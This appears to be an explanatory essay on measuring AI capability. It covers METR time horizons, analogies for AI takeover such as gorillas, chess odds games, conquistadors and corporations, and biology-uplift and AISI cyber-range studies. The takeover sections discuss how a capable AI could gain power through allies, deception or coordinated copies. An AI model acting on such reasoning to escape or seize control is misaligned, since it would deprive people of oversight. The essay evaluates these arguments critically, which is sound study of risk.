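The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Two bands are weak evidence for a curve, and all of these horizons except October's 50% one lie well outside the bands. But the same pattern appears in METR's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, where the agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

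### Naam's thirtyfold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks figures like these discredit the famous charts. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

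His argument has already entered the wider debate. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses it to answer a critic who cited METR's trend as a sign that transformative AI is close.

The gap is real, but its size depends on what Naam compares. He projects his benchmark figures for the agents at OpenAI and Google from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than taking them from METR measurements. He uses the rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. For OpenAI, the projected horizon is almost nine hours, or 33 times 16 minutes. The longest 80% horizon he reports from METR itself is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure, the gap is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. These lower figures may be too small because the newest agents are probably better than Mythos Preview was, but the higher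 ones rely on a rule that nobody has checked at such lengths.

METR's use of newcomers explains much of the rest. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the task's area may finish a METR task up to ten times as fast as the people whose times set its length. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would take, a 16-minute task there could be more than two and a half hours long on METR's scale. Allowing for that factor of ten leaves about a threefold gap for OpenAI and a fourfold gap for Google. Messier instructions, stricter judges and work that can't be graded automatically could plausibly account for that. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the result as a whole.

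So Naam is right that nobody should read an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of an insider's work. He is less convincing when he calls the charts wrong, since METR had already given the same caution about its own numbers. His better point is that if dependable performance on real work improves much more slowly than benchmark horizons do, forecasts based on the benchmarks will become less accurate each year. The table above is consistent with this slower improvement at 80% reliability but not at 50%, so the disagreement is partly about which level of reliability matters. Newsroom America reports that people still disagree about how to interpret the gap.

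### Comparing what the work costs

Another way to compare an AI agent with a professional is by how much each gets done for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which the person is.

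METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, much of it spent on ideas that didn't work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, although METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

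Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

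This test is harder than most of METR's suite because the agents started from something that skilled people had already improved dozens of times, and they had to lower a number further rather than find a correct answer. But it is a single contest, and stronger models have come out since. It is more useful to a customer than a time horizon, because an agent slightly worse than an engineer may still be worth having at a tenth of the price.

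### The comparison with a professional

Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours means that, with METR's harness, the model succeeded about half the time on self-contained programming, machine-learning and security tasks that take a skilled newcomer about that long. METR's confidence interval for the horizon runs from just under three hours to just over twelve.

A five-hour horizon at 50% success doesn't establish that the model is as good as a professional at five-hour tasks, or half as good. METR bases task lengths on the people who succeeded, and the horizon doesn't account for how many others failed. A model that succeeds half the time is equal to professionals if half of them give up or get the task wrong, but far less reliable if nearly all of them succeed. A claim of parity requires the success rate of people on the same tasks, with a similar time limit.

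An agent can also be worth more to an employer than its success rate suggests. Infobae reports a survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The sample is tiny, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model. Still, their preference makes sense if they can run several agents at once, keep the successes and throw the rest away. It doesn't show that the agent could do the engineer's job alone, and the researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models.

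The right horizon for a claim about danger depends on who would be doing the work. An intruder is new to the computer network they break into, so METR's times may be more accurate for them than those of OpenAI's researchers, who know their own systems. But the intruder's task also differs from METR's, because people defend real networks and a failed attempt may alert them.

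## Testing analogies between AI and other stronger parties

Nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a much more capable AI system, and no benchmark can reproduce one, so people predict the result from other cases in which one party was stronger. Those who expect AI to be dangerous point out that gorillas depend on us for their survival, that chess engines beat everyone who plays them on equal terms, and that a few hundred Spaniards led the overthrow of the Aztec Empire. Corporations are usually cited as a counterexample, because they can do far more than any individual and haven't wiped us out.

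The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: two cases are alike in some known respects and the first has a further feature, so the second may have it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might well be inhabited, because they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, as Earth does.

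Similarities strengthen an analogy only if they are relevant to its conclusion, so counting them is a poor way to judge it. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logical properties are no reason to infer that lines of the same length do.

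The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causally connected with the outcome in the first case, and the second case to lack nothing essential to that connection. Paul Bartha later relaxed this to allow other connections, such as a mathematical proof, but he still wants a clear link between the shared features and the outcome, and some reason to think the same link could hold in the second case. These conditions give the first three steps of a test, and a search for counterexamples is the fourth.

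1. State the features that the two cases share.
2. Say how those features produced the outcome in the first case.
3. List the differences that could prevent the same outcome in the second case, or make it easier.
4. Look for another case with the same features and the opposite outcome.

Reid's argument is weak at step 2, because the similarities he lists explain little of why Earth has life. The Moon is a counterexample at step 4. It travels round the sun with us, gets its light from the sun and turns on an axis, but has no inhabitants. This shows that Reid left out something important, such as air and water, though it doesn't prove that the other planets are lifeless.

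### Gorillas and the source of human power

In an interview with the NZ Herald, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said of gorillas, "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He calls this the gorilla problem and doesn't want people to be in the same position with superintelligent machines.

Russell also used apes to answer a critic named Kelly, who doubted that "smarter than humans" means anything, since intelligence has many dimensions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, and rightly adds that this does not protect them from people. Two minds may be impossible to rank overall, like the system and the person who tied on equal weights in the earlier example, but one can still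 end up in control of the other.

Hesse set out analogies in two columns, which makes the gaps easier to see.

| Gorillas and people | People and AI systems |
|---|---|
| People do better than gorillas at most mental tasks | AI systems do better than people at a growing number of mental tasks |
| People inherit what earlier generations learned | AI systems learn from much of the same record |
| People cooperate in very large groups | Copies of an AI system may be able to cooperate closely |
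| Gorillas did not make people | People make AI systems and can test them |
| People decide what happens to gorillas | AI systems may come to decide what happens to people (inferred) |

The main dispute is about which of the first three rows explains the last one. *AI risk management navigating myths and realities* (Campanella, 2024) gives the common answer that humans developed much bigger brains, which led to "effective world domination". If so, a machine with a better mind than ours might dominate us for the same reason.

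Grace thinks this gets the history wrong. In her view, people became powerful mostly by sharing and accumulating small discoveries, and without this, individual human intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". A poacher is dangerous to a gorilla because he has a rifle, which no poacher could have invented from scratch. The fourth step of the test supports her, because our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time people were cleverer than gorillas but had nothing like control over the gorillas' future.

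But intelligence still matters in the cultural explanation. Chimpanzees have had at least as long as humans to accumulate inventions, and they haven't done it. Teaching doesn't close the gap either, as Nim Chimpsky showed. So some mental difference seems necessary to explain why humans built up so much culture and other species didn't. Accumulated culture explains most of the growth in human power since people became able to build it up.

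This changes the argument about AI more than it weakens it, because a model that has learned from a large part of what people have written starts with much of our accumulated knowledge. But Grace's account does undermine the idea that a system somewhat cleverer than a person would quickly have technology somewhat better than ours. Someone twice as clever as anybody else can buy a larger share of what everyone else has produced, but they don't get medicine that is twice as good, and geniuses today live much like other people. Grace expects that AI systems would also mostly add to what everyone can use, and that their owners would be paid for the systems' work.

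She mentions an exception. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve one of difficulty ten, then society can't either, and the first AI system to do so overtakes the best individual and humanity at once. OpenAI's recent proofs may be an example. Weapons programmes and vaccine factories are different because they depend on the work of thousands of people.

The most important difference in the table is that people make AI systems. Gorillas couldn't test early humans, train them or keep them out of the forest. Being able to do the equivalent with AI ought to be a large advantage, but only if the tests can detect bad aims and companies hold back systems that fail them, even when those systems would make money.

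Grace offers elephants and gnats as a case with the opposite outcome. Elephants are far more intelligent, but they don't rule gnats or have obviously more control over their surroundings. The best reply is that elephants want nothing that gnats have. Gorillas, by contrast, breed slowly and live on land that people want for farms and mines, so they suffer even when nobody wishes them harm. The gorilla analogy therefore depends on a conflict over something both parties need. It is good evidence that a species can lose control of its future without anyone attacking it on purpose, but it gives no reason to think that AI systems will want what we need.

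### Chess engines and missing pieces

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known users of the chess analogy. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, they expect a superintelligent AI to take over the world and kill everyone, whoever builds it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* traces this to their view that nobody really knows how to make an advanced system's actions fit human interests. They use the chess analogy to address the question of how exactly a machine would defeat us. A beginner playing a strong chess engine can be confident of losing without being able to name one move the engine will make. Anyone who could predict all its moves would play as well as it does.

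The chess analogy is a good answer to people who feel safe because they can't think of a way for an AI system to win, but it doesn't show that there will be a contest. Chess engines are a counterexample to the idea that superhuman ability is dangerous. They have played far better than any person for decades and have harmed nobody, because their objective is limited to the game and they can only choose moves. So the analogy applies only once someone has shown that a system has aims opposed to ours and the means to pursue them.

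The chess analogy also assumes equal resources. Chess players begin with the same pieces, whereas people would own nearly everything at the start of a conflict with AI. Games between grandmasters and engines that start with pieces missing, which players call giving odds, provide evidence on what happens when the sides are unequal. A knight is usually valued at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

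The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero now has versions adapted to play at a material disadvantage. The table gives some of their results, counting a draw as half a point.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz, a few minutes | 88% |
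| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A queen | Bullet, even faster than blitz | 50% |
| Jeffery Xiong | Its queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% |

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Nakamura was the world number two when he lost 14–2 despite having an extra knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose the rook match too, especially by such a margin. So at high speed, skill can make up for a disadvantage that would normally decide a game between masters.

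Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a handicap large enough for a top human player to beat Leela. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games, with Leela playing without its queen and its opponent without a knight. At the quickest time limits, Leela scored over 86% against international masters and a grandmaster. Once Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won 20–14 after losing the first day. The runner-up lost 25–32, and the other masters and grandmasters who tried didn't come close to an even score.

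Leela did this by making games long and complicated. It often played for blocked positions in which the human couldn't make progress without giving material back, and a win over it took more than 70 moves on average. This kind of resistance is much less effective against an opponent with time to think. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), Kaufman, posting as lkaufman, described a match at an hour each plus 30 seconds a move as the ultimate test of whether an engine could give a grandmaster a knight. Benjamin won the match. According to later posts in the thread, Leela struggled without its queenside knight but scored evenly without its kingside one.

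A much weaker player can also win with enough extra material. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own rating at about 1100 on the Elo scale and that of the engine Stockfish 14 at 3549. The expected score of the weaker player under the Elo formula is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference in rating. Here D is 2,449, which gives about one in 1.3 million. With an extra rook the amateur won about 2% of games against Stockfish, with two extra bishops about half, and with an extra queen about 90%. Having an extra queen means starting with 30% more material, and this was enough to turn a hopeless game into an easy one.

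Stockfish had no special training for these positions, though, and such training makes a difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares Leela's result against Lenderman, 14 wins and 2 losses in 18 games, with those of another engine, Komodo Dragon. Komodo had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, or 33% of the points. Komodo is also far stronger than any person in an even game. Skill at playing with fewer pieces is therefore partly a separate ability, and a test with equal resources can miss it.

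These results may not apply to conflicts outside chess. In a LessWrong discussion of titotal's experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader objects that a clever party with few resources wouldn't start such a battle. It would make alliances, deceive people, hide, and gather resources in secret until the odds improved. None of this is possible in chess, so the odds games may understate what intelligence can do. They may also overstate it, because both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and an engine can practise as many games as its developers can pay for. People in a real conflict could also bring in more resources halfway through. Still, the results show that the cleverer side doesn't always win, and that the outcome depends on how large its disadvantage is and how much time the other side has to think.

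### Whether intelligence brings power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that games mislead people about where power comes from. Games like Go and Diplomacy isolate and reward a certain kind of strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate.

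Many people define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of domains. Patel argues that, by this definition, Stalin must have been among the most intelligent people who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, it doesn't necessarily bring power, since physicists have that skill and don't run the world. Someone who switches between the two definitions can mistake a system's skill at mathematics for evidence of its power. Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power, but he argues that training a system to be good at coding and similar work is not strongly correlated with making it powerful.

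Patel thinks intelligence has larger effects on groups than on individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds only a modest link between IQ and income for individuals but a strong link between average IQ and national success. The national link is weaker evidence, because rich countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, which he finds more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

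Grace's evidence supports the same conclusion. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but doesn't give them control over anyone. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than their voters. She doesn't see why a lead in intelligence should eventually overcome a lead in money, allies and social standing. AI systems also start with a particular disadvantage, because people can't check the systems' values and so have a reason not to trust them.

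One objection is that the most powerful people are a poor guide to what helps someone gain power. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve across eight billion people, with a correlation of 0.5, so that intelligence accounts for a quarter of the variation in power. The most powerful person would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average in power but only about 3.2 above average in intelligence, and more than five million people would be at least as intelligent. Physicists could therefore fail to run the world even if intelligence were one of the best routes to power. It is also hard to imagine someone with an IQ of 70 becoming president. The extreme cases show only that other traits also matter a good deal.

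Grace considers the related objection that humans are so alike in ability that comparing them tells us little about a much larger gap. She doubts this because poor and excellent human performance often differ widely. In chess, for example, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. Her answer is fair for systems slightly above the human range, but it is a guess for systems far above that range.

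Another objection is that even if groups hold the power, this is not reassuring, because an AI system can run as thousands of nearly identical copies, while a person has to persuade other people to cooperate. One reader, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines copies that combine a great physicist's understanding of the world with Trump's feel for people, all working towards the same ends. This is the best reply to Patel because it uses his own account of power, but the copies would have only part of what he says power requires. A thousand coordinated copies can still have no bank account, factory or authority over anybody, and they would need to get these from people or take them.

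The size of the advantage also depends on how far performance can improve beyond the human level, which Grace calls headroom. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic. She guesses that many tasks have a lot of headroom but considers the question open. A commenter on her essay replies that a small advantage can be enough to win a competition, since a firm that is slightly better at business can drive out most of its rivals. That is true of markets where the winner takes nearly everything, but in many other markets a slightly better firm earns only slightly more than its rivals.

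### Conquerors with small armies

The conquest analogy is meant to show that a small party can take over a large society without being stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital had. Francisco Pizarro kidnapped the Inca emperor and then took Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports across the Indian Ocean, including some that controlled important trade routes.

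Steel, guns and horses helped the conquistadors win, though historians and others disagree about how much. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, taught them to use it and sailed home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. The conquistadors also had experience of earlier conquests, made ambitious plans and were good at finding local allies, who did much of the fighting.

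The most serious challenge to this account is disease. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, and it may be wrong to credit the conquerors with the effects of disease. How much of the conquest disease explains depends on how much power a society loses when most of its people die. If an empire that outnumbers its attackers 1,000 to 1 loses 90% of its strength, it still has an advantage of 100 to 1, and the conquest remains surprising. But if its commanders die, an empire may lose a much larger share of its power than of its population. If it loses 99.9% of its power, the two sides are equal and the conquest is no longer surprising.

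Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese victories, because people around the Indian Ocean weren't as vulnerable to the invaders' diseases as people in the Americas were. But these victories are weaker examples of conquest, because Afonso took ports and trade routes and left most of the region's empires standing. The choice of examples may also be biased, since people remember the conquerors who succeeded. This is less of a concern here than usual, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell.

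AI systems differ from conquistadors in ways that could make them either less or more dangerous. The conquistadors already wanted gold and land when they arrived, and they could get a hearing by invoking a distant king. An AI system would have neither such desires nor such backing unless training or people provided them. But a language model has learned about our societies from an enormous amount of text, whereas Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed.

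Japan is the best example of the opposite outcome. In the 1850s it faced Western powers with much better ships and guns, but within a few decades it had modernised its economy and armed forces and kept its independence. Its leaders had time to see what was happening, were no less skilled at diplomacy than the foreigners, and acquired the foreigners' technology. So it matters whether people would have comparable AI tools of their own and enough warning to use them.

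The rest of the analogy is mostly about allies. The conquistadors needed only to join one side of an existing quarrel and come out on top. A conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them would look more like this than like a war of humans against robots, and the advisers might end up with much of the winners' power. They might do so without having more power than all of humanity, which people who imagine a war against robots may think is necessary. The history doesn't show how often such a plan succeeds, or that an AI system would form one.

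### Corporations as superhuman agents

Grace tests the standard three-part argument for existential risk, described earlier, by replacing "superhuman AI system" with "corporation". Corporations act as though they have goals, because goal-directed behaviour is useful. Those goals differ somewhat from ours, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals we want. A company that pursues only revenue may do well for a time and then use its influence to harm people. Corporations can also do far more than any individual can, and they accumulate money and power. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take control of the future and ruin it.

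Most people think corporations cause real problems that societies can roughly keep under control. If the premises are as true of corporations as they are of AI, but the conclusion is false for corporations, then the premises on their own don't establish the conclusion for AI. In terms of the four steps, she has found a case with the same features and the opposite outcome.

She notes the obvious replies that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, and that corporations may not be intelligent or coherent enough to be dangerous. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences has to include them in the original argument, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

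She is right, but the argument can be repaired by naming the limits on a company. A company relies on employees to carry out its plans, and they may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. It can't copy its best engineer or make decisions faster than its staff can meet. It also needs living customers. An AI system might escape each of these limits to some degree, so the argument depends on how many a particular system has escaped. A system that works for a company whose staff read its output has escaped few of them.

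Patel's automated firms make the corporate analogy less comforting. A firm with no human staff would have nobody inside to object to an illegal order, and it could add workers by copying them. Our long experience of living with companies comes entirely from companies staffed by people.

Even companies with human staff haven't always stayed under control, and the danger from them has depended much more on what they were allowed to have than on how clever they were. The East India Company had its own army, which won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757 after Robert Clive persuaded the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. The Company later acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes. A modern supermarket chain has far more computing power and better-educated managers, but it has no soldiers, and courts can enforce their judgments against it.

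### From possible to likely

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that there is enough reason to take it seriously and investigate it. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. The fluid was also attracted to metal points, so he suggested that lightning might be too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

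The analogies with gorillas and conquerors support the weaker kind of conclusion. They make it reasonable to investigate whether people could lose control to a more capable party, and they refute the claim that this could never happen. They can't provide a probability, because how often the stronger party wins depends on which cases we count. If we count gorillas, Aztecs and Incas as defeats, and gnats, Japan and our own survival among corporations as escapes, the stronger party wins half the time. The rate would be close to zero if we counted every company separately, and close to one if we counted only cases in which the stronger party wanted the weaker one's land and nobody could restrain it.

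More analogies usually strengthen a conclusion, but less so when they share an assumption. The gorilla, chess and conquest analogies all assume that the stronger party's aims already conflict with the weaker one's. If an AI system's aims don't conflict with people's, all three analogies fail, so using three adds little support over using one.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conclusion, and no analogy of this kind could justify that much confidence. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly, but she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Of the four comparisons, only chess has measured success rates, because players can repeat the contest hundreds of times under known conditions. Those rates are for an engine missing a piece against a master with a few minutes to think, and nobody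 knows how to convert them into odds for a whole society.

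## Judging what people could do with a capable system

The analogies with gorillas, chess engines and conquistadors don't matter if someone who wants to do harm uses an AI system as a tool. The argument then depends on uplift, which is how much more that person can do with the system than with the other means available to them.

Any uplift figure depends on what the system is compared with. Suppose a beginner succeeds at a task 2% of the time with a textbook and a search engine, 10% of the time with last year's AI model and 12% of the time with the new one. The beginner's chances with the new model are six times those with the textbook and search engine, but only 1.2 times those with the old model. Uplift can also be negative, for example if a confident wrong answer delays the beginner by a week. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift"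 as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Written questions about virology

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one AI model's results, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack. The report uses only the 107 questions without images, so VCT scores for different models may be based on different sets of questions.

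Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22%. When the test came out in 2025, the best model beat 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities.

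Zhang and colleagues also gave VCT questions to novices from fields such as English and philosophy, who alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The last column of the table converts the scores into a rough percentage of questions answered correctly. It assumes that every question has five statements and that mistakes are independent, so someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions right.

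| Who answered | Questions right | Implied share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists with the internet only | 22.2% | 74% |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | 77% |

On those assumptions, the novices without AI did little better than a coin toss on each statement, and with AI they did slightly better than the experts. The strict scoring makes the improvement look larger, because it turns a rise of 22 percentage points in accuracy on single judgements into a fivefold rise in the score. Strict scoring has some justification, though, since one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment. A bigger limitation is that only ten people took the written tests.

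The whole study had 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Because this is a ratio of odds, accuracy rose by a smaller factor, from about 5% to just over 17%. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while the novices with AI scored 25%.

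AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But we would expect it if AI helps mainly by finding the right source, because it would then help little for anyone who already has that source.

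### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The others had only the internet.

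The participants attempted five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical.

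Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, or roughly 31 and 14 people. Only nine people succeeded, so the confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

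Other measures suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. The difference in growing cells was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions.

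### Why the results differ

Tacit skill, the kind people learn by watching and practising, is part of the explanation. An AI model can describe healthy cells, but a beginner still has to recognise them under a microscope. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, ahead of any single AI model.

Tacit skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because growing cells requires a lot of it and AI seemed to help most there. The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, which involves analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. That task is much closer to a written test, but the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

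The difference between novices and experts probably matters more here. Experts wrote the VCT questions in technical language and included all the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what the problem is, describe it to the model and notice when the answer is wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Heavy users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than light users.

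Models have also improved since the trial. Most of it used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only when it was nearly three-quarters over. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could enable. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show how much AI would help with either.

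### A multiplier of 1.4 over five steps

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the true figure has a 95% probability of being in that range, and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

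A project with several tasks could magnify both this seemingly modest effect and its seemingly moderate uncertainty. Suppose a project has five steps, a novice without AI has a 20% chance of completing each one, and AI multiplies each chance by the same factor.

| Multiplier at each step | Effect on the whole project | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI makes no difference) | 1 | 1 in 3,125 |
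| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 0.22 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 5.8 | 1 in 540 |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 123 | 1 in 25 |

So the same trial is compatible with AI making the project less than a quarter as likely to succeed, or more than a hundred times as likely. A policy-maker who is reassured by "1.4 times" is assuming that the project has only one step, or that the true figure is close to the middle of the interval.

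However, the extremes in the table are unlikely. The multiplier can't be 2.62 for every task, because 55% of people without AI could already grow cells, and 2.62 times 55% is more than 100%. People who succeed in one task also tend to succeed in another, so the benefits can't just be multiplied across tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying 1.42 by itself over three tasks would give 2.9. The table is mainly useful for showing how little we can infer about a whole project from an estimate for one task.

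### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for the models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, in which an attack on a company takes 32 steps from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours, but gives no human success rate to compare with the models' results.

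In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reports the first success on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

By December AISI had tested models on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route that its makers planted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

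| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 attempts, 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |
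| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run, median 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run, median 15.4 hours |

The Last Ones range has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real network, any step might expose the intruder. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, 81% of attacks would raise an alarm before they finished. At 1% per step, 28% would. An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it in time, which a range without defenders can't measure either.

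Zero Energy's computers have automatic protection, but no human or AI responds to attacks. The network is also small, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he also considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models can break into some share of British organisations by themselves. The two statements don't conflict, because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

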